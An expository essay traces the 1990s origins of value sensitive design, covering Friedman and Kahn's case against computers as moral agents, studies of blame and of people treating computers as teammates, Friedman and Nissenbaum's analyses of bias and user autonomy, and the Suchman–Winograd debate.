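# The Origins of Value Sensitive Design: Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn in the 1990s

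## Who were Friedman and Kahn, and what did they argue before the approach had a name?

Value sensitive design is an approach to building technology, especially computer systems, in which designers account for human values throughout the design process. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter H. Kahn Jr. laid its foundations in the United States in the early 1990s, some years before Friedman named it in 1996. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, gives the usual definition, which adds that designers do this "in a principled and comprehensive manner". It defines a value as whatever "a person or group of people consider important in life". This includes things like morning tea and nice manners, but the paper focuses mainly on values of ethical weight, such as privacy, autonomy and fairness.

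Value sensitive design opposes the familiar view that technology is neutral. On that view, people can put a tool to good or bad use, engineers make sure it works, and the rest is up to users, managers or legislators. In *Value Sensitive Design*, a short account for general readers, Friedman argues that designers choose a tool's properties, and that those properties make some values easier to realise than others. She accepts that much also depends on what the user wants, since a screwdriver is suited to turning screws but people also pry and dig with it. The philosopher Brey (2009) classes value sensitive design as an approach within computer science rather than ethics, which fits its first audience of people who build systems.

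Friedman and Kahn had predecessors. In the 1950s Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, urged people to take control of their machines and stop worshipping them. Weckert (2007), in *Computer Ethics*, quotes his warning that human understanding of machines has to keep pace with their performance. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, wrote in 1972 that the individual computer scientist "can and must decide" what computers do to society. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued in 1980 that the design of an artefact can settle questions of power. Participatory design, a movement with Scandinavian roots, involved future users in designing the systems they would work with. In the United States, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility published the proceedings of a 1990 conference on the subject. It also published a collection of course syllabi that Friedman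 edited with the computer scientist Terry Winograd, which is listed in the bibliography of *Consequences of Computing*.

Friedman and her colleagues later presented Wiener and Weizenbaum as the forerunners of their approach. The 43 references in the founding paper, *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), include a book by Weizenbaum and several works on participatory design, but nothing by Wiener or Winner. The paper also draws on Ben Shneiderman, a leading figure in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. In his conference keynote *Human Values and the Future of Technology* (1990), Shneiderman proposed that every project begin with a "Social Impact Statement" and warned that confusing systems allow users and designers to "blame the machine". Friedman and Kahn took up roughly the same problem two years later.

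### Computing and moral development

Friedman earned both her degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Value Sensitive Design Research Lab's *People* page. The first was in computer science and mathematics, and the second was a doctorate from the School of Education in 1988. Her advisers there were Elliot Turiel and John Ogbu, whom she thanks in the preface to *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019). The 1992 paper lists her at Mills College in Oakland and Kahn at the University of Houston, but gives her correspondence address as Colby College in Maine, where she was an assistant professor of computer science. She was still at Colby in 1995, and she and Kahn moved to the University of Washington in 1999.

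Turiel is a psychologist who studied under Lawrence Kohlberg, and his best-known claim is that people, even quite young children, distinguish two kinds of social rule. Moral rules concern harm, fairness and rights. A child who thinks hitting is wrong will usually say that it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Conventional rules, such as how to address a teacher, coordinate life within a group. Children accept that another school might have different conventions or that someone in authority could change them. Psychologists test for this distinction in interviews. They ask for a judgement, alter the rule or the authority behind it, ask again, and then ask for reasons.

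This training shows much more in how Friedman and Kahn thought values should be studied than in what they argued about computers. They do not use the distinction in their case against computers as moral agents. They cite Turiel at the end of the 1992 paper, as one of the sources for the interview and observation methods they recommend. In an example closer to the theory, they write that students who set the privacy policy for their own school's electronic mail must draw on a basic understanding of privacy rights and work out specific rules for a new situation. The clearest echo is in Friedman's later account of the approach, where she holds that values such as justice and welfare keep their moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them, though how they are expressed in practice can vary between cultures. A society's belief in slavery, for example, does not make slavery acceptable.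 This is close to Turiel's test for a moral rule, though she does not mention him there.

### Can a computer be a moral agent?

The 1992 paper opens with the Internet worm, the smart missiles that hit civilians in the Persian Gulf war, and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave cancer patients fatal overdoses. Such disasters had prompted a surge of interest in responsible computing, but Friedman and Kahn wanted the phrase to mean more than limiting harm. They therefore turned from the consequences of an act to the question of who or what can be a moral agent, meaning someone or something that can bear responsibility for the act.

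Their test case is an intensive care system that monitors patients and adjusts their drugs without human involvement. They ask whether the system itself would be even partly to blame if it gave the wrong drug, either because it checked fewer variables than a doctor at the bedside would or because its programmers did not foresee an unusual patient.

Friedman and Kahn compare two deaths on a mountain. In one, the ground settles and dislodges a boulder, which kills a hiker. In the other, someone who wants the hiker dead pushes the same boulder, knowing what it will do. Only in the second case is someone to blame, and they attribute the difference to intentionality, by which they mean at a minimum the capacity for beliefs, desires, understandings, intentions and volition. Whether a computer can be to blame therefore depends, on their account, on whether it can have such states.

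The artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy had said that even a thermostat has beliefs, since it believes that the room is too cold and acts on that belief. Friedman and Kahn see two ways to read such a claim. The first lowers humans to the level of machines by treating our beliefs and choices as by-products that cause nothing. They admit that nobody can prove this false, any more than a person can prove that she is not a brain in a vat. But they find no positive reason to believe it. If it were true, it would be hard to explain why our species ever came to have such experiences, and we would have to give up the difference between accidental and intended harm.

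Alternatively, the claim might raise machines to the level of humans. Friedman and Kahn argue against this using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by matching symbols according to a rule book. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position. Friedman and Kahn conclude that moral agency requires intentionality, that human intentionality causes human actions, and that a computer "as we can conceive of it today" cannot have intentionality. Humans, but not computers, can therefore be responsible for what happens through computers.

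The last of those premises is the least well supported. Friedman and Kahn note that Searle's argument drew 26 commentaries when it first appeared and say they think he has defended it well, but they do not address the best-known reply, that understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rule book and symbols even if the man has none. They also allow that something other than a brain might one day have a mind, so their conclusion applies to the computers of 1992 and not to machines in general.

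A more difficult objection accepts everything Friedman and Kahn say about minds. Brey (2014) observes that a number of philosophers of technology had by then argued that some or all artefacts can be moral agents. One version of the argument compares computer systems to people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers, whom we judge by the duties of their role. On this view, a computer system also acts for others, and it has a kind of intentionality, whether or not it is conscious, because its makers have directed it at human abilities and behaviour. If that is enough for agency, Friedman and Kahn's initial requirement was too strict, and the Chinese room argument is irrelevant.

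The objection shows that "agent" can mean less than Friedman and Kahn took it to mean, but it is much less convincing as a reason to blame a machine. We hold a broker to account because she understood her duties and could have acted otherwise. Without those facts, what remains is a faulty instrument and the people who made, bought and trusted it. Brey similarly concludes that even future robots with some capacity for moral deliberation would probably lack features that full moral agency requires. The objectors have a point about how entangled people and systems are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) stresses, technological artefacts affect which decisions people make and how they make them, and this makes it harder to say who is responsible for what. Friedman and Kahn would hardly disagree, since the second half of their paper is about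 this influence.

### Three practices and what to do about them

Friedman and Kahn argue that design can go wrong in two ways. A system can reduce its users to a mechanical role, so that they no longer feel responsible for what they do with it. It can also seem to be an agent with its own wishes and intentions, so that users shift some of the responsibility onto it. Friedman and Kahn look for both problems in three practices of the time.

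Friedman and Kahn begin with interfaces that imitate a person. Weizenbaum had reported that adults confided in DOCTOR, his simple conversation program, as if it were human. The sociologist Sherry Turkle had met children who accused a tic-tac-toe game of cheating. In a more worrying case, an experimenter simulated a failure at a nuclear power plant and gave the operators an expert system to help them. Although he had told them its limits beforehand, they expected it to "know" that the cooling system had failed without anyone entering the fact. These cases are decent evidence that people credit computers with knowledge the machines lack, though none of them concerns blame.

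Friedman and Kahn's remedy is an interface that does not imitate a person. They favour direct manipulation, in which the user acts on objects on the screen. To delete a file on the Xerox Star or the Apple Macintosh, for example, she drags its icon to a picture of a trash can, which makes it clear that she deleted it. They base this argument on the form of the interface and offer no data on whether users of such systems take more responsibility.

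The part on delegated decisions has aged best. Its example is APACHE, a computer model, not yet in clinical use, for determining when to withdraw life support from patients in intensive care. If such a system turned off the equipment itself, the family would see it as a decision-maker, and the staff could distance themselves from the choice to end a life. Some of APACHE's developers wanted it only to advise, and had written that "computer predictions should never dictate clinical decisions". Friedman and Kahn doubt that this is enough protection. If the advice proves good year after year, staff come to trust it and act on it somewhat automatically, and a doctor who disagrees finds herself challenging the whole medical community. The system then dictates the decision, even though its program hasn't changed.

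Friedman and Kahn present that story as a conjecture. It matters for the later method because the fault they describe lies as much in the hospital as in the software, so a designer who examined only the software would miss it. They therefore recommend participatory design, and cite a project in which hospital nurses helped decide which problems a record-keeping system should solve and how. They suggest that people who have helped shape a system in this way are more likely to see themselves as responsible for its use.

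Finally, they criticize teaching software. GREATERP, a tutoring program for beginners in the programming language LISP, interrupted a student as soon as she entered something it classed as an error and sent her back to its own solution, even when her approach might have worked. They argue that such software takes over the student's responsibility for learning, and that when learning fails, people conclude that the program failed to teach. They prefer spreadsheets, databases and word processors because the student decides what to use them for and judges the result.

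Friedman and Kahn call these ideas "broad approaches and design sketches" and end with a request for research. They write that philosophy can justify a position but seldom explains why a problem arises in practice or what would resolve it. For that, designers need evidence about how people actually think, and moral psychology already had ways to get it, including interviews about hypothetical cases and observation of people at work. Friedman and Hendry trace the three-part method of value sensitive design to this paper. It certainly contains the conceptual part, but the technical part consists of comments on other people's systems, and the empirical part is still a proposal.

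### Asking students who is to blame

Friedman acted on the proposal with Lynette Millett, her co-author at Colby. In *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), they asked whether people who blame a computer mean it or are only borrowing moral language. They interviewed 29 male computer science majors, with an average age of 23, at a leading research university in California. The students were all undergraduates, and each interview lasted an hour and a half.

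The students first said whether computers can make decisions and have intentions. They then judged two stories. In one, a computer error gives a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, a computer that rates job seekers rejects a qualified worker by mistake. Each story had three versions: the system ran with no human involvement, a person with little authority or expertise (such as a hospital orderly) operated it, or a person with both (such as the attending physician) oversaw it.

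Of the students, 79% said that computers can make decisions and 45% said that computers can have intentions. Altogether, 83% credited computers with at least one and 41% with both. The 83% is less dramatic than it sounds, because nearly all the students, whichever side they took, based their reasons on the computer being a deterministic, rule-following system. They agreed about how the machine works but disagreed about whether following rules counts as deciding. Every student who thought computers make decisions added that these differ from human decisions. The belief that computers have intentions looks even weaker, since none of the students who held it could give more than a vague reason for it.

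On average, 21% of the students, about six people, consistently blamed the computer itself for the error. Neither the level of human involvement nor the choice of story made a significant difference, but so few students blamed the computer that the study could have detected only a very large effect. The students' reasons are more informative than the count. The percentages below are shares of the reasons they gave, averaged over the stories and versions.

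| | The computer | The people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for blaming | It took part in the events that led to harm (96%) | They fell short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence (80%) |
| Reasons for not blaming | It lacks the agency that blame requires (97%) | They met the expected standard (55%) or deferred to an authority (41%) |

Friedman and Millett conclude that even some people who know computers well hold them at least partly responsible for errors. The table also supports a weaker reading, that some of the six may have meant only that the fault lay in the machine. Saying that the computer took part in the events names it as a cause, in the same way that the falling boulder in the 1992 example was a cause of the hiker's death. Students who blamed people spoke of standards and negligence, which students who blamed the computer hardly ever mentioned. The coding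 of reasons was also the least reliable part of the analysis, with two scorers agreeing on 74% of them, compared with 96% of the judgements.

The sample also limits the result. All the students were majoring in computer science at one university, and they judged invented cases. Friedman and Millett tried to recruit as many women as men, but too few women were in the major. The study also had no comparison group of people who know less about computers, who might be expected to blame computers more often.

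Friedman and Millett drew advice for designers from these findings. Other researchers had shown that people respond to computers socially, and some wanted to build on that response. Friedman and Millett opposed this, arguing that a system should make clear to its users that a human "who", not a computer "what", is responsible for the consequences. The interviews did not involve an interface, so they do not show whether such a message would have changed the minds of the six.

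## What did the 1996 article say about bias and user autonomy?

Friedman named the approach in *Value-Sensitive Design*, a seven-page article published in late 1996 in *interactions*, a magazine for people who design and study computer interfaces. The article focuses on two values, freedom from bias and user autonomy. Friedman had worked on both with Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Princeton University's Center for Human Values who had already written about accountability in computing.

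Much of the article's material came from work that Friedman and others had already done. Of its 21 references, six are to Friedman's own papers and collections, including the 1992 paper with Kahn, and four more are to chapters in a book she was then editing. The rest include trade-press reports on airline reservation systems and philosophical works on autonomy. She and Nissenbaum had also held workshops with other designers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, on reducing bias in 1995 and on user autonomy in 1996. S. K. Roth, who helped write up the first workshop, had studied how ballot design affects the way people vote, and Friedman cites that study in the article.

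### What counts as a biased system

The article's account of bias comes from Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems*, a research paper published the same year. Friedman and Nissenbaum call computer systems biased if they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. They consider discrimination unfair when a system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns a bad outcome, on grounds that are "unreasonable or inappropriate". This definition is narrower than the general sense of "bias" as a slant and, unlike the statistical sense, involves a moral judgement.

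Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of a program that advises a lender on whom to give credit. The program is not biased if it turns down people who have repeatedly failed to pay their bills, because a lender can reasonably want to avoid such customers, but it is biased if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames. A random fault that lowers one such person's rating is unfair to her, but it is not bias, since it could affect anybody next time. A systematic error is not bias either unless it is unfair. In the Persian Gulf war, Patriot missiles became less accurate the longer their computers had been running, and at least 28 Americans died at Dhahran as a result. They don't count this as bias because the error, however serious, was not unfair.

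The definition does not specify which grounds are unreasonable, so anyone who applies it has to make a moral argument. Two people could agree about everything a program does and still disagree about whether it is biased. Surnames are an easy case, but it is harder to say whether a lender may count an applicant's neighbourhood against her if people who live there default more often.

### Ranking flights

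The paper's opening example is the software that American travel agents used to book flights in the 1980s. American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo dominated the market. Other airlines complained to the US Justice Department that both systems were biased.

An agent typed in what the customer wanted and received a ranked list of flights. The ranking favoured journeys on which a single airline flew every leg. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's example, a traveller flies American from Phoenix to New York and then continues to London. Other things being equal, American's onward flight ranks above the British one, although the traveller has to change planes and go through customs either way. The rule therefore consistently disadvantaged foreign airlines, which flew few or no routes inside the United States, and domestic airlines that did not fly abroad.

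The display made this worse. Each screen showed only two to five options, and agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so an airline could lose a great deal of business from a small disadvantage in the ranking. Travellers also lost out, since they had good reason to think an independent agent was describing their options accurately.

Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 systems from fields including banking, education, medicine and law. They distinguished three kinds of bias by source, and airline reservation systems can illustrate all three. The 17 selected cases can show that each kind occurs, but not how common it is.

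Preexisting bias exists before the system does and comes from society or from individuals who influence the design. It can enter a system without anyone intending it. Friedman's article cites a 1987 study by Huff and Cooper of how designers' gender stereotypes affected their educational software. An airline that chose a ranking rule to favour its own flights would also introduce preexisting bias.

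Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from the way programmers turn human matters into rules. A small screen forces some flights onto later pages, so any ranking that repeatedly puts the same airlines there produces technical bias, even if nobody meant to disadvantage them.

Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the design is finished, because knowledge has changed or the users differ from those the designers expected. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine the same ranking rule in a system built only for domestic airlines, where it causes no systematic unfairness. If international airlines then join, the rule puts them at a disadvantage, although no one has changed the program. Friedman and Kahn had a similar worry about the APACHE model in intensive care, where the hospital's habits changed but the software did not.

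Emergent bias is the hardest kind for designers to deal with, because they cannot find it by inspecting the program. Friedman and Nissenbaum advise them to anticipate where the system is likely to be used and to state that it is unsuitable for settings they cannot design for. To address preexisting bias, they want designers to understand society's prejudices as well as the system's specification. They conclude that freedom from bias should count alongside reliability, accuracy and efficiency when people judge a system's quality.

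### Objections to the three kinds

In an early response, *The Politics of Computer Systems and the Ethics of Design*, Brey (1998) wrote that he knew of no other study that systematically considered how computer systems violate justice. He found the three kinds of bias well supported and helpful for locating the stage of design at which a bias enters. But he wanted to sort biases by political effect rather than by cause, so he separated "user biases", which disadvantage some users (as when blind people cannot use an interface), from "user constraints", which go against the interests of all users. Brey also pointed out that, as well as changing the software, it may be possible to change the society around it. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, similarly stress a duty to deal with the social origins of bias as well as with biased software.

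The causes can be hard to tell apart. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, uses the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that detects when a car hits a bump and reports the location, so that a city knows where to repair its roads. Wealthier neighbourhoods have more smartphones, so they get more than their share of repairs. One could call this bias preexisting, because the inequality was there before the app; technical, because the app needs a certain kind of phone; or emergent, because the designers misjudged who would use it. Stinson concludes that the scheme is a good starting point but too coarse, and that where a bias lies in a system should be treated as a separate question from who is responsible for it.

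That is a fair criticism of the scheme as a classification, but the overlap matters much less when designers use it as a set of prompts, because a team that asked any one of the three questions about Street Bump would have found the problem. Another of Stinson's cases supports the 1996 paper. Friedman and Nissenbaum had imagined a program that lets planes take off in alphabetical order of airline. In 2020, Toronto school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two extra weeks for lessons. Alphabetical order is harmless when everyone gets the same thing in the end, but it disadvantages people late in the alphabet when there isn't enough for everyone.

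### Bias in machine learning

Friedman and Nissenbaum were writing mainly about rules that people wrote by hand. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples, so a bias in the examples can enter the system without anyone writing it down. Recent papers on fairness keep the 1996 categories but change what they cover. *From Bias to Accountability* (2025), on auditing AI that works with geographical data, treats training data as one way preexisting bias enters a system. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines preexisting bias as bias that originates in the data, and "emerging" bias as bias that comes from the organisational processes that use the model. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) examines COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The paper cites the 1996 article but divides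 bias among the model, the training sample and society, with no separate category for emergent bias.

Some readers think emergent bias is the most useful of the three. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article first published in 2019, says that it "almost perfectly captures the risks inherent in machine learning", where older biases can combine and put particular groups at a disadvantage. This stretches the original idea somewhat, because a model trained on skewed data is biased from the start, which makes the bias preexisting. Emergent bias better describes a model that keeps learning after its release, or one that a hospital buys and uses on patients who differ from the population its makers tested it on.

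The 1996 article is famous, but its way of defining bias has not become standard. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, credit Friedman and Nissenbaum with being the first to address bias in computer systems explicitly, but found that 155 of the 189 papers they reviewed on AI bias from four leading venues (82%) gave no working definition of it beyond a mathematical or technical one. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 articles by topic. Only three of the 18 topics concerned social and ethical bias, and some researchers treated bias as a statistical setting to adjust rather than a fault. Counting topics is a crude measure because topics differ in size, but both reviews suggest that many researchers measure a difference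 between groups without arguing, as the 1996 definition requires, that the grounds for it are unreasonable.

Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, reject the assumption that an unbiased model is automatically fair. Their objection applies more to loose modern uses of "bias" than to Friedman and Nissenbaum, who included unfairness in their definition and set aside the word's neutral sense.

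Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Bias to Positionality* that bias is always a departure from some standard. When a program decides who gets a loan, the law or a principle of equal treatment can supply that standard. When someone chats with a language model or asks it for a story, there is often no decision to audit and no neutral answer to compare with. They propose asking instead what position the model's output reflects, and how its data, its makers' instructions and the conversation produced that position. The argument is persuasive for stories and conversation, but the older definition still works for the cases Friedman and Nissenbaum meant it to cover. A language model that screens job applicants allocates opportunities, and one can still ask whether its grounds for doing so are reasonable.

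### The microphone without a switch

A system that treats all its users equally can still serve them badly. *User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum's (1996) proposal for the second workshop, defines autonomy as "the capability to act on the basis of one's own decisions", guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Their example is a colleague they call Jim, who was delighted to have video-conferencing equipment put in his office. After his first session he found that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he could not tell whether anyone was still watching or listening. He fixed an index card to the camera that he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone.

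The workshop's report, published in January 1998, describes four ways a system can undermine autonomy. It adapts this framework from Friedman's 1996 article and her 1997 paper with Nissenbaum on software agents.

The simplest is a missing capability. The report's example is a multimedia workstation from a leading American computer company, which had no simple hardware switch for turning off the microphone during a video conference, so users could not easily get a moment of privacy. In *Eliminating a Hardware Switch*, a chapter in Friedman's book, John Tang presents the missing switch as a design decision that involved weighing economics and values, not simply an oversight. A checklist would help a designer who had forgotten the switch, but one who had left it out for economic reasons would need to be convinced that the user's control was worth the cost.

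A system may also have a capability that is too complicated to use, for instance because it takes a long sequence of key presses or more training than the user finds reasonable. The system may also hide how it works. The report's example is a mail filter that learns what its user wants. It may perform very well, but she does not know which messages it deleted or why. Some researchers had tried to solve this by having the program point to a similar situation in which it had recommended the same thing. According to the report, this still hides the underlying rule, so she cannot check whether it matches her principles. The remaining problem is misrepresentation, as when the text on a software package leads a buyer to expect something the program cannot do.

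Several of these are ordinary usability complaints, and the report acknowledges that many of its recommendations also serve usability. The mail filter, however, raises a problem of autonomy that a usability test might miss. Its user may be entirely satisfied and get her work done faster, but she has handed over a decision without knowing the terms. The microphone is a less clear example, because Jim's own reasons and goals remained intact but he lacked a means of acting on them. His problem could equally be described as a loss of privacy. In Brey's terms, the missing switch is a constraint and not a bias, because it works against everyone who uses the machine.

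### Limits on autonomy

The participants came from universities and companies such as Xerox and Bellcore. They brought cases from their own experience, some of which complicate the ideal. One group had built a prototype to teach US Navy students how to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and students who explored them came to understand the plant well. The Navy's representatives objected that they wanted students to learn "the procedure". The report concedes that they had good reasons, since crews rotate and a fixed routine is more reliable under stress. But when equipment breaks, a technician needs to understand the alternatives.

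Another participant worked on an animation program that placed few restrictions on its users. This made it fast and flexible but also more likely to crash. Some users might accept more crashes in exchange for control, while others might give up some control for reliability, so no single design would suit everyone.

The report therefore does not treat more autonomy as always better. Safety can justify restricting both malicious users and well-meaning users with poor judgement. People may also have to give up lesser desires to reach their own more important goals. A standard interface may prevent people from arranging things as they like, but it also saves them from relearning every system they use, which leaves them with more control overall.

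The report recommends that designers start with a small but powerful set of functions and hide the rest until the user needs them. It also recommends that designers make their assumptions visible, let users reverse their actions and adapt the system, and involve users before making the major decisions. The advice is sensible, but parts of it conflict. Hiding functions reduces complexity, but a user who doesn't know that a setting exists is hardly better off than one whose system lacks it. The report notes that capability and complexity usually increase together, and leaves the balance to the designer's judgement.

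### A method or a case for one?

Friedman's article and the work behind it made a good case that designers should consider values, with examples from real systems and definitions precise enough to disagree with. The analysis of bias was also practical, because each source of bias suggests a different place to look. A design team in 1996 could have checked its own product for the three kinds of bias and the four threats to autonomy.

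A method would also have to help the team find out which values were at stake in its project, since nothing in the two frameworks would lead it to, say, trust or physical safety. The team would need a way to proceed when values conflict, as they did in the Navy's training program, and evidence about the people concerned. Friedman and Kahn had called for such evidence in 1992, and Friedman and Millett had collected some in their interviews, but the autonomy framework rests on conceptual analysis and on cases that designers reported.

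The two halves of the work also differ in whom they consider. The discussion of autonomy is about users. Jim's microphone would also pick up the voice of anyone who dropped by his office, but the framework does not account for such visitors. The study of bias had already considered people other than users, though it did not make this a principle. In the reservation case, the users were travel agents, but the bias disadvantaged travellers and rival airlines.

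## What did the 1997 book bring together?

Friedman's edited collection, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, appeared in 1997, a year after she named the approach. CSLI Publications, the press of a Stanford research centre, published it with Cambridge University Press as number 72 in a series of lecture notes. The book has 320 pages and 17 chapters, roughly half of them new and the rest reprints of recent articles.

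The first seven chapters cover ways of thinking about values in design, starting with the paper on bias. The next six are about computers that resemble persons and include Friedman and Kahn's 1992 paper and the study of blame. The last four, under the title "Practicing Value-Sensitive Design", deal with particular systems, including the workstation that lacked a microphone switch.

The publisher's description of Friedman's book raises questions that designers face once they accept that they build values into their systems. People disagree about values such as free speech, property and privacy. Whose values should count, and on what basis should some override others in, say, a database? How can designers act on values inside a company that expects them to bring in revenue? The contributors had no common answer, and they gave conflicting advice on two subjects.

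### Sorting speech into categories

The first disagreement was about The Coordinator, an office messaging program that Terry Winograd had developed with Fernando Flores. They based it on speech act theory, which holds that to speak is to act. Someone who says "I'll send it by Friday" is making a promise as well as describing the future. Users chose a kind of act, such as a request or a promise, from a short menu, wrote the message, and entered its timing relative to earlier and later acts. The program kept track of commitments and warned users when one might not be kept. Winograd and Flores believed that people are often unaware of the commitments they make at work and would cooperate better if they had to state them.

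In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto, objected that The Coordinator imposed discipline on workers. Her title adapts Winner's question about whether artefacts have politics. She argued that people often work out what a remark means as they talk, so a speaker may have no fixed intention to label in advance. She also drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks's study of teenagers who called themselves hotrodders. Adults had invented the category "teenager", but the hotrodders invented their own and decided who belonged and how members should behave. In The Coordinator, by contrast, the designers chose the categories and workers had to use them to describe their own conduct. The program also kept a record that colleagues could later use against one another.

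Suchman took some of her best evidence from the program's designers. Flores and his colleagues had written that it worked best where users were "relatively confident about their own position" and their power. Suchman concluded that the program helped to reproduce an existing order, although its designers had presented it as a cure for confusion.

Winograd replied that she had mistaken a practical tool for a complete theory of human behaviour. In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994), he compared The Coordinator to bookkeeping. His grandfather had run a small business out of his pocket, using it to pay suppliers and hold customers' money. As the business grew, he needed to know what each sum was for, and the tax authorities would not rely on his memory. A company with 10,000 employees around the world has the same problem keeping track of promises. Standard categories restrict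 what people can record, but they let strangers make and keep agreements.

Winograd also conceded that The Coordinator and its successors had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for organising researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He agreed that people must help draw up the categories that describe their work, and that no set of categories captures everything that matters to them.

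The journal that carried the debate published twelve commentaries. Friedman included one of them, Thomas Malone's two-page *Commentary on Suchman article and Winograd response*. Malone (1994) cited his own work on messages that combine some fixed fields with free text, and on software that users can reshape. His keywords, "semiformal systems" and "tailorable systems", suggest a compromise in which people keep some shared structure but can change it. This would meet part of Suchman's complaint if workers, and not only their managers, could make the changes.

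Friedman's book does not include Suchman's answer to her critics, which narrowed the dispute. In *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995), Suchman accepted that categories can help people as well as constrain them. She was concerned with who defines them, and for whom. She wrote that managers' interests are not oppressive in themselves, but that presenting them as universal makes other people's interests invisible. She added that she regarded Winograd, with whom she had worked for years in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, as a role model for thoughtful design.

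Suchman has the better argument on this narrower point, and Winograd nearly concedes it in what he says about participation. His comparison with bookkeeping works well for dates and deliveries but less well for intentions. Two firms can check whether money changed hands, but whether "I could look at it on Friday" is a promise depends on how both people take it. However, neither Suchman nor Winograd had systematically studied people using the program. Suchman relied on its designers' writings and on other researchers' reports that users ignored parts of it, and Winograd relied on his experience supplying such systems.

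The debate gave concrete form to the question of whose values count but did not settle it. Shilton's (2018) review of 30 years of research, *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, still lists the question among the field's controversies.

### Should a computer be a teammate?

The second disagreement was about how designers should respond to people's tendency to treat computers socially. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and four colleagues contributed a review of the evidence. The experiment in *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) is an example of how the group worked.

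They asked 56 undergraduates to rank 12 items, including a flashlight, a compass and two quarts of vodka, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer that had its own ranking. The students didn't know that the program derived this ranking from theirs. If a student put an item second, for example, the computer put it fifth. The computer's ranking therefore differed from every student's to the same degree, and the computer gave every student the same information about the items.

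The researchers varied only what they told the students beforehand. They told half that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were individuals working with a green computer. Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

The team name made no significant difference. But students who expected to share the computer's evaluation felt more like part of a team, rated its information better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its ranking. The published test statistic implies a difference in the rankings of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large.

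The students' evaluation depended on the computer, so they had a practical reason to cooperate with it, which could explain some of this without a social response. But it doesn't explain why the same information seemed friendlier, and other experiments had no shared evaluation. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave 48 people either a computer that issued confident commands or one that made hesitant suggestions. People with dominant personalities rated the dominant computer as more competent, and submissive people preferred the submissive one, although both computers gave the same basic information.

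Nass and his colleagues could fairly say that designers cannot avoid social responses by leaving out a cartoon face. A few lines of text are enough to prompt them, even in experienced users who know that a machine does not warrant such treatment. If people will respond this way regardless, a designer might as well make the response useful. Nass and his colleagues suggested that designers might be able to "leverage the powerful effects of team dynamics" by making users more aware that they depend on the computer.

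Friedman, Kahn and Millett opposed designs of this kind because they could hide the people responsible for what a system does. The experiments strengthen their case in one respect, since people gave more credit to the same information for reasons unrelated to its quality. This is harmless in a desert game, but in intensive care it could make people more likely to defer to a program's advice, a danger Friedman and Kahn had feared with APACHE.

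The two groups could thus accept the same findings and still give designers opposite advice. Friedman and her co-authors had the stronger moral argument, but their remedy looks doubtful if plain text alone prompts a social response. None of these studies tested whether a more sociable computer changes whom its users hold responsible, a question that connects the two lines of work.

The findings may also depend partly on when the studies were done. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 study by Nass's group and did not find the effect. Heyselaar points out that the original participants used computers every day, but mostly for writing, so a computer that behaved socially was new to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) nevertheless predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots, which are newer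 and give stronger social cues.

### Statements of social impact

The book also offered designers some practical help, and not only in its last part. In *Social Impact Statements*, a paper that became the book's seventh chapter, Shneiderman and Rose (1995) set out what the statement Shneiderman had called for in 1990 should contain and who should check it.

They modelled it on the environmental impact statement. The design team would write it early enough to affect the system's requirements and budget, and simply enough for users to understand. It would describe the system, its benefits and its likely problems, such as layoffs or a loss of privacy, and explain how people would make decisions. It would also weigh individual rights against benefits to society. A review panel would hold public hearings, request changes and enforce the final version. The panel might be the legislature for a state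 agency, or the industry's regulator for an airline.

Shneiderman and Rose tried out their list of issues on a system they were helping to redesign for the Maryland Department of Juvenile Justice, which funded the work. About 600 employees used the old system to handle 50,000 case referrals a year. The list raised questions that a specification could easily have missed:

- Medical staff need to know if a young person is HIV positive, but do caseworkers, or the victim of an assault?
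- Should a case stay on someone's record after a finding of not guilty?
- If the records list offences, should they give equal attention to finding a job or staying off drugs?
- What will happen to the clerks if police departments send in their referrals electronically?

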